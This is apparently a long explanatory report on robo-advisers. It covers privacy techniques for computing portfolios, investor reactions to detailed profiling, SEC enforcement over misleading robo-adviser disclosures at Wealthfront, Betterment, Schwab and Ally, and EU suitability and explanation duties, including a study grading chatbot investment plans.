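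Computing portfolios on encrypted data would not have prevented this, since a firm needs readable names and email addresses to write to its clients. The list was useful to a fraudster because the people on it dealt with an investment firm and would expect messages from it. If the marketing software had also held details of their mortgages and spending, the fraudulent message could have mentioned them and been more convincing. A firm that builds fuller profiles should therefore keep them out of its marketing tools.

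### How investors react to a fuller profile

Bonelli (2026), in *Financial Digital Twins and Conversational AI in Robo-Advisory*, tested whether people value closer profiling and whether it worries them. In an online experiment, 336 adults who had recently invested each read about one of four fictional robo-advisers. Two used a standard questionnaire on age, horizon, risk tolerance, income and goals. The other two used a "digital twin", a profile that changes with the client's life and could include income pattern, spending, debts, household needs, tax position and expected life events. One adviser of each kind presented its recommendation on a plain dashboard and the other through a conversational AI. All four recommended the same portfolio of 60% global shares, 35% bonds and 5% cash.

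| | Standard, dashboard | Standard, chatbot | Twin, dashboard | Twin, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived personalisation (1–7) | 3.72 | 3.96 | 5.15 | 5.40 |
| Privacy concern (1–7) | 3.91 | 4.03 | 4.83 | 4.74 |
| Would accept the portfolio, perhaps with small changes | 43.9% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 72.1% |
| Would hand over, out of $10,000 | $3,612 | $4,304 | $4,735 | $5,933 |

On average, the digital twin raised perceived personalisation by 1.43 points (±0.10) and privacy concern by 0.81 points (±0.14), with approximate 95% margins calculated from the standard errors. The chatbot raised perceived personalisation by 0.24 points and privacy concern by almost nothing (0.01), although a chatbot in real use would collect whatever people typed into it.

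Bonelli acknowledges the experiment's limits. Participants came from the author's professional and academic networks, 60% lived in Italy, and they reported their own investment experience. They said what they would do with imaginary money. Several scales were also weak. Cronbach's alpha measures how well answers to questions on one topic agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Perceived personalisation scored 0.77 and privacy concern 0.70, but trust scored 0.43, intention to adopt the service 0.26, and the sense of control over one's data 0.13. The experiment therefore can't show whether a digital twin makes people feel less in control. The estimated effect of privacy concern on willingness to adopt the service was negative, but its confidence interval included zero.

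Even the two reliable scales partly measured whether participants had read the scenario. The personalisation scale included the statement that the adviser "appeared to consider future life changes", and the digital-twin scenarios mentioned expected life events. The privacy scale included a statement that the personalisation seemed to require sensitive financial information, which the same scenarios listed. Large effects on these scales are therefore unsurprising.

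The portfolio was equally personalised in all four scenarios. Among participants who saw a dashboard, the share who would accept the same 60/35/5 split was 16 percentage points higher when they had read that it came from a digital twin. If real clients behave similarly, a firm could gain business by announcing that it analyses their spending, whether or not this changes the advice. Bonelli recommends letting users inspect and correct their profile, see which assumptions influence the recommendation, and withdraw permissions. Clients could then see if a firm had collected their spending data without using it.

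### Calculating a portfolio without seeing the client's data

A firm could instead use a client's data without being able to read it. Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers in such a way that a computer can do arithmetic on them while they stay scrambled. With the simple model from the section on standard portfolios, it could work like this:

1. Clara's phone calculates her risk aversion, 3, from her answers. It encrypts the number 1/3 with a key that only she has.
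2. The firm divides the expected premium on shares by their variance, 0.04 ÷ 0.0256, which gives 1.56. This figure is the same for every client.
3. The firm multiplies Clara's encrypted number by 1.56 and returns the result, still encrypted.
4. Her phone decrypts it and gets 0.52, so she should hold 52% in shares.

A simplified example shows why the last step works. Suppose the phone hides 1/3 by multiplying it by a secret number, 7, and sends 2.33. The firm multiplies this by 1.56 and returns 3.65, and the phone divides by 7 to get 0.52. Real schemes use much harder mathematics and add random noise, so nobody can recover the hidden number by guessing the multiplier.

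Byun, Ko and Lee (2023), in *A Privacy-preserving mean–variance optimal portfolio*, encrypted investors' risk aversion and tested the method on American shares. The hard part was enforcing limits on the holdings. Suppose the formula gives holdings of 70%, 50% and −20% in three funds. A negative holding means selling borrowed shares, which retail services seldom allow. Replacing −20% with zero leaves a total of 120%, so the firm has to solve the problem again without the third fund. But the firm can't see which of the encrypted numbers is negative. Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication well, but testing whether a number is below zero requires an approximation built from many of these operations.

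Byun, Ko and Lee handled such limits with a loss of accuracy they considered acceptable. The loss depended on the number of assets and how closely their prices moved together, so a firm would have to test the method on its own funds. A later paper, *A privacy-preserving robo-advisory system with the Black-Litterman portfolio model* (Ko, Byun and Lee, 2023), extended the approach to a model that combines market prices with an investor's own views about returns.

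Multi-party computation hides data by splitting it between computers. Suppose Clara wants to calculate 52% of her savings without revealing that she has €10,000. Her phone picks a random number, 73,214, and sends it to one server. It sends −63,214 to another, so that the two numbers add up to 10,000. Each server multiplies its number by 0.52, giving 38,071.28 and −32,871.28, and the phone adds the results to get €5,200. Neither server has learned what she owns. Real systems make the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that even their size reveals nothing. The servers can also compare hidden numbers, but only by exchanging messages. The protection fails if the servers share what they hold, so different organisations should run them.

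Ko, Lee and Byun (2026), in *Advancing financial privacy*, combined the two techniques. Such a combination can use encryption for the arithmetic and joint computation for the steps that encryption handles badly. The earlier model "entirely collapses" under complex constraints such as box constraints, which set a minimum and a maximum for each holding (for example, between 5% and 30% in each fund), while the new model still works. The new model also did better when the only limit was a ban on negative holdings. Ko and colleagues report that its portfolios are close to optimal in economic terms and that it is computationally efficient.

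Box constraints matter for personalisation as well as for safety. A firm might use them to limit a bank employee to 5% in bank shares, or to keep at least 30% in cash for someone about to buy a house. Without these limits, an adviser could keep a client's risk aversion private but could not fit the portfolio to circumstances like these.

Small errors from approximation are tolerable by comparison, because holding a few points too much or too little in shares costs almost nothing.

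### What the portfolio gives away

If Clara buys the funds through an account with the same firm, the firm will see that she holds 52% in shares. It can then divide 1.56 by 0.52 to get 3, the risk aversion she encrypted. Encryption hides her risk aversion from the firm only if she trades elsewhere or if the firm can't work it out from her portfolio.

With standard portfolios, the firm learns less about each client. If it offers only portfolios with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in shares, Clara takes the 50% portfolio, and the firm learns only that her risk aversion is probably between about 2.5 and 4.2. The rounding costs her less than 20 cents a year on €10,000.

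A firm with a simple enough model doesn't need to compute on encrypted data. The French firm could put its scoring rule and nine portfolios in an app that runs on the client's phone and sends back only a number from 2 to 10. Competitors could then study the rule, but so could clients and researchers. An interpretable model with few inputs therefore helps with both explainability and privacy. Computing on encrypted data is more useful when the model is too large for a phone or the firm wants to keep it secret, and in those cases the advice is also harder to explain.

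### Adding noise instead

Differential privacy protects people against someone who sees the result of a calculation, not against the firm that performs it. The firm adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's record, and any set of results $V$,

$$\Pr[x(D)\in V]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[x(D')\in V]+\delta$$

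where $x(D)$ is the published result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, one person's record can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations*, applied this to a fund in which 1,000 simulated people pool their money. The manager knows each contribution, but outsiders who see the fund's holdings should not be able to work it out. The manager picks the least risky mix of 28 large American shares that reaches a target return, and can't spend more than the total contributed. Ordinary noise might overstate that total and lead the manager to overspend, so the algorithm subtracts a safety margin and then adds noise that can never exceed the margin. The figure it uses is therefore never above the true total.

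Suppose each person contributes between €0 and €1,000, and the total is about €500,000. If the total is the only private limit, the paper's formula gives a margin of about €15,700 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.00025. The fund plans with roughly 3% less money than it has and must hold a slightly riskier mix to reach the same target. In the experiment, this raised the variance of its returns by about 1%. The noise has no effect on risk when the target is low enough to leave money to spare, and a target that is too high can't be met even without noise.

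This matters little for a pool, but everyone in the pool gets the same portfolio. Personal advice has to depend strongly on one person's data, which is what differential privacy is designed to prevent. Suppose a firm has two profiles, Clara's and the more cautious Paul's, and each client's phone adds the noise before sending the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the phone can send the true profile at most 62% of the time and must send the wrong one the other 38%. Since mistaking Paul for Clara costs him €52 a year on €10,000, he would lose about €20 a year on average. Differential privacy is better suited to training a model on many clients' records, which is the role Pedicini and Mascia give it in financial data analysis.

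The methods have different costs:

| Method | Accuracy | Computing | Customisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Small errors, but the 2023 method failed under box constraints | Heavy, because encrypted data is much larger | Possible for each client, but comparisons are difficult |
| Multi-party computation | Can be almost exact | Many messages between servers | Possible for each client, if the servers don't collude |
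| Noise added to a pool's total | Variance about 1% higher in the experiment | Very little | None, since everyone has the same portfolio |
| Noise added on each client's phone | Wrong profile 38% of the time in the example | Very little | Mostly lost |

The extra computation encryption requires is probably manageable for a mix of six funds, but it is a bigger obstacle for neural networks like Pishehvar's. Shim, Jeon and Lee (2024) note in *High-Efficiency Homomorphic Encryption Techniques for Privacy-Preserving Data Learning* that the encrypted data and the noise in the results both grow with the size of the original data, which makes machine-learning models less accurate and slower to train.

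### Explaining and checking advice the firm can't see

The client can still get an explanation when her data is encrypted. Clara's phone has her answers and the decrypted result, so it can write the explanation itself. It can also send the firm a second encrypted request with one answer changed, and show her how the portfolio would differ. The firm would not know which request was real. As with Robex's adjustable graphic, however, she still can't tell whether the original advice was right if the model is secret.

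Checking suitability is harder. If the firm receives only an encrypted risk aversion, it doesn't know that a client needs her savings in three years to buy a car. The app could check her answers for contradictions, as the ACPR recommends for online sellers, and ask her about them before encrypting anything. But nobody at the firm could notice something odd and call her. The firm also wouldn't know if a software error had put cautious clients in 90% shares, unless it could see their holdings or they complained. In related work on encrypted machine learning, Byun, Lee and Lee, in *Parameter-free HE-friendly Logistic Regression*, describe the "extreme difficulty" of validating a model on encrypted data. The firm could test its system on thousands of invented clients, as Scherer and Lehner did with the German services. This would find faults in the rule, but it wouldn't identify real clients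 who had misunderstood a question.

A firm could avoid these problems by collecting the questionnaire in readable form and encrypting only the risk aversion it derives from the answers, but this would protect the client mainly from an outside company that did the computing. The firm could still recalculate her risk aversion from the answers whenever it liked, and her income, debts and household details would be as exposed as before.

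French sellers must keep the client's information and the reasons for the advice, but if she complains, a firm that can't read its records can't show that it advised her properly. If only the client has the key, she could refuse to unlock answers that helped the firm's case, or lose her phone and be unable to prove her own. The firm could instead store an encrypted, dated copy of her answers and split the key between her, the firm and an ombudsman, so that any two of them could open it. Either side could then use the record in a dispute with the ombudsman's help, even if the other refused to cooperate. But the firm and the ombudsman could also read her answers without her consent, so she would have to accept that risk, and the firm could not honestly promise never to see her data.

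## United States: enforcement over what robo-advisers told their clients

French law requires a seller to give each client written reasons for a recommendation, and the European Union has its own explanation duties. The United States has no general rule of this kind, but its law makes investment advisers fiduciaries, who must act in the client's best interest and can't put their own interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, explained this duty in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) and confirmed that it applies to robo-advisers.

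The duty has two parts, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to learn about the client's finances, experience and goals, and to give only advice that it reasonably believes is in her best interest. It must also monitor her account as often as the agreed service requires. The duty of loyalty requires it to disclose all material facts about the relationship, roughly those that would matter to a reasonable client. It must also eliminate its conflicts of interest or describe them specifically enough for her to understand and consent to them. Telling her that the firm "may" have a conflict isn't enough if it already has one. Disclosure also doesn't excuse advice that is bad for her.

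The SEC preferred these broad principles to detailed rules. Its staff came closer to asking for explanations in their February 2017 guidance, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). They suggested that robo-advisers describe what the algorithm does, its assumptions and limits, and how it uses the client's answers. They also suggested warning clients who pick a portfolio that doesn't match their stated goals, as some of the French clients who went from 8 to 10 may have done. But the National Law Review points out that the staff's recommendations "do not have the force of law".

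A robo-adviser in the United States can usually assign a client to a portfolio without telling her which of her questionnaire answers determined the choice. If it does describe how its service works, the description must be accurate. The SEC can penalise a firm for a careless misstatement, even if it did not mean to mislead anyone.

### How tax-loss harvesting works

Two of the SEC's cases concern tax-loss harvesting, which some American services offer to reduce clients' tax. Suppose Dana buys fund A for $10,000 and its value falls to $8,000. The service sells it and puts the $8,000 into fund B, which tracks a similar index. Dana's portfolio has hardly changed, but she now has a $2,000 loss for tax purposes. If she made a $2,000 gain elsewhere that year and pays 15% tax on gains, the loss saves her $300.

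She may have to pay much of this back later. Fund B cost her $8,000, so if it rises to $10,000 and she sells it, she will owe $300 in tax on the gain. If she had kept fund A and sold it at that price, she would have owed nothing. Harvesting therefore often works like an interest-free loan. If she invests the $300 for ten years at 5% a year, it grows to about $489, which leaves her about $189 after she pays the $300, before tax on that growth.

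The wash-sale rule limits this. As Perkins Coie explains, Dana can't use the loss that year if she buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days before or after the sale. If she puts another $2,000 into fund A at the same price ten days after the sale, she replaces a quarter of what the service sold. A quarter of her loss then doesn't count that year, and her saving for the year falls from $300 to $225. She can usually claim that quarter when she sells the new shares. A purchase at another firm can also trigger the rule, but the service can't detect it unless she links that account.

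Harvesting is highly personalised, even when the portfolio is standard. If another client holds the same fund but bought it for $7,000, he has a gain where Dana has a loss, so the service should not sell his holding. But Dana would struggle to check whether the service was working, because she can see the trades it made but not the ones it missed.

### Wealthfront's monitoring claim

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront stated in a paper on its website that it monitored all the accounts it managed for each client to avoid wash sales. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) that Wealthfront had not programmed its software to do this. Wash sales could happen when the service rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade.

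At least 31% of the accounts in the programme had some wash sales during that period, but wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016. On a $2,000 loss taxed at 15%, disallowing 2.3% for the year would postpone about $7 of the $300 tax saving. If all accounts harvested similar amounts, the affected ones had roughly 7% of their losses disallowed for the year, which would postpone about $22.

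The algorithm's behaviour may have been reasonable, since a firm might accept an occasional wash sale to keep a client's portfolio at the right level of risk, and it can't easily refuse a trade the client orders. The firm could have said "We try to avoid wash sales, but rebalancing and your own trades can cause them", which is accurate and no harder to understand than the false description.

Wealthfront paid a penalty of $250,000 and had to send every client a copy of the order. The penalty also covered other violations, including paying bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without the required disclosures, and sharing favourable tweets by its own employees and investors without revealing their financial interest. Like the other firms that settled in the SEC orders discussed here, Wealthfront neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case was among the SEC's first enforcement actions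 against robo-advisers.

### How Betterment's explanations became outdated

Betterment's main claim about tax-loss harvesting, that its software scanned each account for losses every trading day, was generally true until January 2016. Betterment then split clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days, because of limits on how much trading it could handle. If a fund fell on Tuesday and recovered on Wednesday, a client whose account was scanned on Monday and Wednesday would miss the chance to harvest the loss. Betterment did not analyse how the change would affect clients or tell them about it, and some of its marketing still described daily scanning until 2019.

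The SEC described this and two other problems in *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). The averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Problem | Period | Clients or accounts harmed | Potential tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning on alternate days | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Restrictions on clients with two kinds of portfolio | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | $310 |
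| Two coding errors that switched harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

The second problem arose because, from September 2017, Betterment let clients combine one of its portfolios with one designed by another manager. Both might use the same funds, so selling a fund in one portfolio and buying it in the other could cause a wash sale. Betterment therefore programmed the software not to harvest losses in asset classes where the two portfolios ranked the same funds differently. This protected clients from wash sales, but those who had customised their investments more could get less from harvesting. Explaining this effect of personalisation took only one more sentence, but Betterment didn't add it until January 2019. The sentence warned that different portfolio strategies might lead to fewer harvesting opportunities.

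The coding errors harmed the fewest clients but cost each of them the most. These clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting, but the software treated it as off. One error lasted nearly three years, until an outside investment adviser who used the platform asked why the software was harvesting so few losses. A professional with many accounts could notice the missing trades much more easily than a saver with one. Betterment credited that adviser's clients about $9,000 for losses missed because of the portfolio restrictions, but did not compensate other clients affected by the restrictions.

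Until April 2021, Betterment had no adequate procedures to make sure that the engineers who changed its software communicated with the compliance staff who checked what the firm told clients. Explanation methods such as SHAP would not have solved this problem. The firm had adopted a policy on governing its algorithms in 2017, but the inaccurate statements continued for almost two more years. It then introduced an annual review of its disclosures by compliance staff and specialists such as software engineers. Such a review might have caught the scanning error years earlier.

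Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, more than twice the estimated $4 million in lost tax benefits. The SEC (2023) announced that affected clients would receive the money.

Such cases may encourage firms to say less. In July 2018 Betterment added a contract term making "no guarantees regarding the frequency and/or timing of tax loss harvests", without notifying existing clients. When it returned to daily scanning in April 2019, it didn't put the word "daily" back in its disclosures. A vague description is less likely to become false, but it tells the client less. The duty to disclose material facts limits how vague a firm can be. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC treated the agreed frequency of monitoring an account as a material fact, although it did not mention tax-loss harvesting.

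### Schwab's cash

The largest of these settlements concerned a much simpler feature, the part of each client's money that Schwab Intelligent Portfolios kept in cash. Schwab advertised the service from its launch in March 2015 as having no advisory fees and "no hidden fees", according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). Schwab's official disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a disciplined method of building portfolios.

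The SEC found in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that three Schwab subsidiaries had worked out for themselves that holding this much cash would leave clients with lower returns in "most market conditions", but until November 2018 did not tell them so. The settlement required the three firms to compensate the affected clients with a total of $187 million.

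Holding part of a client's portfolio in cash can work like a fee. Suppose a client has $10,000, of which $2,000 is in cash, and the firm's bank pays her 1% interest and lends the money out at 3%. The bank keeps $40 a year, which she never sees as a charge but which equals an advisory fee of 0.4%, within the usual range for an American robo-adviser.

Holding cash isn't always a mistake. In the simple portfolio model used earlier, Clara should keep 48% of her savings in a safe account. Even a client whose ideal is 100% in shares would be only about $8 a year worse off on $10,000 if she kept 20% in cash, provided the cash pays as much as other safe investments. Her average return would be $80 lower, but most of that is compensation for risk she no longer takes. If the cash pays two percentage points less than she could safely get elsewhere, she loses another $40 a year. The interest rate on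 the cash therefore matters more to her than the allocation, but an explanation of the portfolio might not mention the rate.

In disclosures accompanying its statement on the settlement, Charles Schwab acknowledged that it earns income from the cash. It also told investors that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", such as when riskier assets do better than cash. Riskier assets usually beat cash over long periods, so this description may not be far from the SEC's "most market conditions", though it sounds milder.

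On 7 June 2022, six days before the SEC announced the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action alleging that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by putting too much of clients' money in cash. The dismissal doesn't prove that the portfolios were suitable, since judges can dismiss lawsuits for reasons unrelated to their merits. The SEC objected to what Schwab had told clients about the cash, rather than to the amount.

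A client who is given no reason for her 20% in cash at least knows that, and she can ask for one or compare services. If the firm tells her that a disciplined method produced the figure, she has less cause to look further. An interpretable model would not have helped her, because the rule was already simple and she needed to know why the firm had chosen it.

### Ally repeats the problem

The SEC brought a similar case on a smaller scale in *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026). From September 2019, Ally put exactly 30% of every "Cash-Enhanced" account in cash and charged no advisory fee. It told clients the cash would buffer them against risk, but not that it had chosen 30% partly because its sister companies earned money on the cash, which made up for the missing fee. Ally designed the account partly to attract novices, and for three years recommended it by default to new robo-advice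 clients.

Ally also claimed that it managed its portfolios according to modern portfolio theory, the approach that began with Markowitz's 1952 paper, but it applied the theory only to the other 70%. This would have been hard for a client to detect, because the theory allows for a safe asset and 30% is a plausible share for many people.

A feature-based explanation would not have revealed the problem either, because every client in these accounts had the same 30% in cash. A truthful explanation would have needed a sentence about the firm, such as "We keep 30% of your money in cash, partly because our group earns interest on it and we don't charge you a fee." Ally added a disclosure of the conflict in August 2025 and paid a $500,000 penalty in March 2026.

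### The proposal to go beyond disclosure

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". It would have applied to advisers and to broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients. Firms could no longer have relied on disclosure and consent for certain conflicts arising from their technology and would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" them, according to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* (2025).

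The case for the proposal is that disclosure works only if clients understand it. Robex's novices often failed to recognise bad advice even when they were given reasons for it. A firm could also test thousands of screen designs and let software choose the one that brought in the most revenue, without anyone at the firm knowing why it worked. The firm would then struggle to explain the conflict of interest clearly to clients. A rule against the conflict itself would protect clients even if they didn't read the disclosures.

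Critics thought the rule covered too much. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reported that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry body, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". According to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, the definition of the technology included algorithms, models, correlation matrices and "similar" methods. On its face, this could include a simple scorecard as well as a neural network, so a firm would gain little by choosing the model that was easier to explain. Critics could also cite the Schwab settlement as evidence that the existing duty covered serious conflicts.

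Both sides made reasonable arguments, but the proposal was not mainly about explainability. It might have stopped Schwab and Ally from setting cash allocations in their own interest. It would have done little about Betterment's outdated claims or Wealthfront's missing software, because those problems came from inaccurate descriptions and coding errors. A narrower rule could have covered only conflicts that a firm can't explain in terms its retail clients would understand.

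The proposal "proved extremely controversial" (freewritings.law, 2025), and the SEC withdrew it and 13 others on 12 June 2025. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it did not intend to issue final versions of these rules. Any replacement would have to start as a new proposal.

### The position in late 2026

The SEC still applies the fiduciary duty to robo-advisers. The Ally case was its first against a robo-adviser under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. The law firm notes that the SEC penalised Ally without finding that clients had lost money, and that under Atkins the agency has mostly relied on the duty to disclose material conflicts rather than the wider duty of care described in 2019.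 A firm would therefore face more enforcement risk for hiding why it chose a portfolio than for choosing one that fits the client badly.

The SEC's enforcement caseload continued to decline in the year to September 2026, when it brought 348 actions of all kinds and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by these totals. The agency's examiners also inspect firms, and Reed Smith lists advisers' duties to retail clients and automated investment tools among the examiners' concerns for 2026.

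No AI-specific rule for advisers has replaced the withdrawn 2023 proposal. Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, acknowledged in February that fear of liability was slowing firms' adoption of AI (Orrick, *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*, 2026). In October he told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026). Democrats in Congress have asked the SEC how it views investment advice from AI agents (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). The commission has had only two members, both Republicans, since Hester Peirce resigned in October (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026*, 2026), so a new version of the 2023 proposal looks unlikely soon.

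## European Union rules on suitability, explanation and AI

The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the main EU law on investment services, requires a firm that gives a retail investor personal advice to explain in writing why the advice suits them. This makes it harder for a robo-adviser in the EU to lower its legal risk by telling clients less, as an American one can. Insurance law has a separate duty to give reasons for products such as *assurance-vie*.

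MiFID II applies to advice from algorithms as well as from people, because EU financial law aims to treat all technologies alike. Salo-Lahti (2022) reports in *Good or Bad Robots?* that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) defines robo-advice as investment advice provided through an automated or semi-automated system that the client uses directly. The firm is as responsible for the system's recommendations as it would be for a human adviser's.

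### From the client's answers to a written reason

Suppose Elena has €20,000 in savings and has never owned shares. She will need €18,000 in four years for a deposit on a flat, and she asks a European robo-adviser what to do with her savings until then.

*On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems* (Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul, 2024) sets out what MiFID II and its implementing regulation require. Before recommending an investment, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience of investing, finances, including how much the client can afford to lose, and objectives, including tolerance for risk. If the firm can't get this information, it may not recommend anything. Any recommendation must meet the client's objectives and carry only risks that the client can bear financially and knows enough to understand.

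Elena can lose €2,000, a tenth of her savings, and still pay the deposit. If she held a quarter of her money in shares, she would lose that much if shares fell by 40% and the rest of her portfolio held its value. A portfolio with half in shares is therefore hard to justify, however much she enjoys risk. The firm can't know this unless it asks what the money is for and when she needs it.

The law therefore requires the firm to personalise its advice to some extent. Suitability is a pass-or-fail test, so the firm doesn't have to find the best portfolio for Elena. On these assumptions, the two safest of the nine portfolios in the French field trial, with 15% and 20% in shares, would pass. A firm with a handful of standard portfolios can comply by recommending one that is safe enough for her, or by turning her away if none is.

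The firm must then give Elena a suitability statement. The implementing regulation requires the statement to "explain how the recommendation provided is suitable for the retail client", with reference to her objectives, the length of the investment, her knowledge and experience, her attitude to risk, her capacity for loss and her sustainability preferences. Part of it might read: "You need €18,000 of your €20,000 in four years, so we recommend a mix of simple funds with 20% in shares. If shares fell by 40%, you would lose about €1,600 and could still pay the deposit."

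The firm could not write this explanation without the facts it had to collect about the client, so personalisation and explanation are in that sense parts of the same duty. A firm that gave every client the same portfolio and leaflet would fail at both.

However, the statement has to show that the portfolio suits Elena, not how the algorithm chose it. Suppose a neural network picked 20% partly because of patterns in her card payments, and a separate program then compared the result with her answers and wrote the two sentences above. They would be accurate and useful to her and might well satisfy the rule, but they would not explain why the network picked 20% rather than 15%. MiFID II also requires information to be fair, clear and not misleading, so the firm could not claim that her deposit had determined the exact figure. It could still use an opaque model if it could justify the results.

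### What ESMA expects of automated advice

ESMA's suitability guidelines, issued in 2018 and updated in 2023, add requirements for robo-advisers. They are not legally binding, but firms must make every effort to comply. According to Vilone and colleagues, a firm should tell Elena how far humans are involved in the advice, that her answers directly affect what it recommends, and whether it also uses other sources, such as her other accounts. It should draw her attention to the important points, for example with pop-up boxes, and offer more detail if she wants it.

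Some firms would have trouble truthfully telling clients that their answers matter. Some German services based the share of equities on a single answer. If one of them told Elena only that her answers determined her portfolio, she would probably overestimate how closely it fitted her.

The guidance also limits how opaque a model can be to a firm's own staff. Salo-Lahti notes that ESMA expects staff to understand both the algorithms behind digital advice and their recommendations. Staff can easily meet this standard with a scorecard, but with a neural network it is less clear whether they would need to understand individual recommendations or only how the system was trained and tested.

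In May 2024 ESMA published a statement on the use of AI in retail investment services. ESMA created no new duties but reminded firms how existing ones apply. Management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and firms should be open with clients about the role AI plays. ESMA warned about staff relying too heavily on AI and about systems whose output they can't explain. The statement also covers employees who use public chatbots for work, even if their managers don't know.

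Some lawyers doubt that rules written for human advisers can work for automated advice. Philipp Maume, whose criticism Salo-Lahti describes, argues that the traditional framework depends on the adviser and the client talking to each other. When a client hesitates over a question on an online form, no adviser is there to notice. Salo-Lahti thinks the existing rules can work, but firms may have to go beyond their literal wording. This seems right, since a firm can make its form clearer without a change in the law.

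### Seven questions an explanation must answer

Vilone and colleagues turned MiFID II and ESMA's guidelines into questions a reader could use to check a piece of advice. A legal expert listed the requirements, and two AI specialists helped rephrase them. The team left out questions about a model's internal workings, which it could not inspect, and kept seven about the advice itself.

They then asked ChatGPT 4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for investment plans for three invented people. Bailey, 25, had $10,000 in savings and student loan payments of $1,000 a month. Morgan, 32, had inherited $500,000 and had a young daughter. Sam had $3 million and wanted to live in luxury. The two chatbots got the same marks on every question.

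| Question | Answered? | What might answer it, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the adviser use to assess the client? | Yes | The chatbot's own text |
| What sources did the advice draw on? | No | Better prompts or further training, or feature attribution for a precise answer |
| How does the advice match the client's preferences and objectives? | Yes | The chatbot's own text |
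| How does the strategy meet those objectives, given the client's horizon, knowledge, attitude to risk and other circumstances? | Partly, and poorly for Sam | Feature attribution or counterfactuals, combined with prompts for step-by-step reasoning |
| What did the adviser do to check that the advice was suitable? | No | The same methods |
| How far were humans involved? | No | No AI technique needed |
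| Is the information fair, clear and not misleading? | No | Automatic estimates of fairness, accuracy and readability |

Vilone and colleagues conclude that the chatbots adequately answered two of the seven questions (28%). The list of questions is more useful than the score. A firm could answer the question about human involvement with one fixed sentence, and the question about sources in much the same way. Expecting the advice to answer the last question makes little sense, because a chatbot's claim that its own advice is fair and clear would prove nothing. The hard questions are the two about whether the strategy suits the client, and they matter most to someone like Elena.

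The test was partly unfair to the chatbots on two points. The invented clients gave no information about their knowledge of investing, and the researchers asked no follow-up questions, so the chatbots had no basis for discussing it. A firm subject to MiFID II would have had to ask clients about their knowledge. Both chatbots mostly told Sam, one of the invented clients, to hire professionals, which may have been good advice but left little strategy to explain.

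The results are also too old to show much about the models of late 2026. When asked to describe itself, ChatGPT 4 replied that it was based on GPT-3.5, an earlier model. Either the reply was wrong, which is a reason not to trust a chatbot's account of its own workings, or the researchers had tested an older model than they thought.

Vilone and colleagues also measured how easy the plans were to read, using a standard formula based on the length of sentences and words. All six scored above 60 out of 100, a level that suits readers aged 13 to 15. But the formula does not measure the quality of the advice, so a simply worded recommendation to put all one's money in gold would also score very well. Robex's participants read short, simple explanations and still struggled to recognise bad advice.

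A firm with a simple scoring rule has little need for the techniques in the last column. It can answer the hard questions by showing which of Elena's answers lowered her score and comparing a bad year's loss with the amount she can afford to lose. The techniques matter for firms whose models are too complex for this, but those firms would still have to show that an attribution or a model's written reasoning matches what the system did.

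### Whether a recommendation is a "decision"

Data-protection law comes closer to requiring an explanation of the algorithm itself. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

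In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. A firm's suggestion that Elena put 20% in shares might also count as a decision, though the firm could argue that it makes no decision about her because nothing happens to her money until she accepts.

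The comparison with credit scoring is imperfect because a lender uses the score to decide about someone else, while Elena uses the recommendation to decide for herself. An ordinary recommendation that she is free to refuse is therefore probably not a decision under Article 22, but neither *SCHUFA* nor the 2025 ruling on credit scoring dealt with investment advice.

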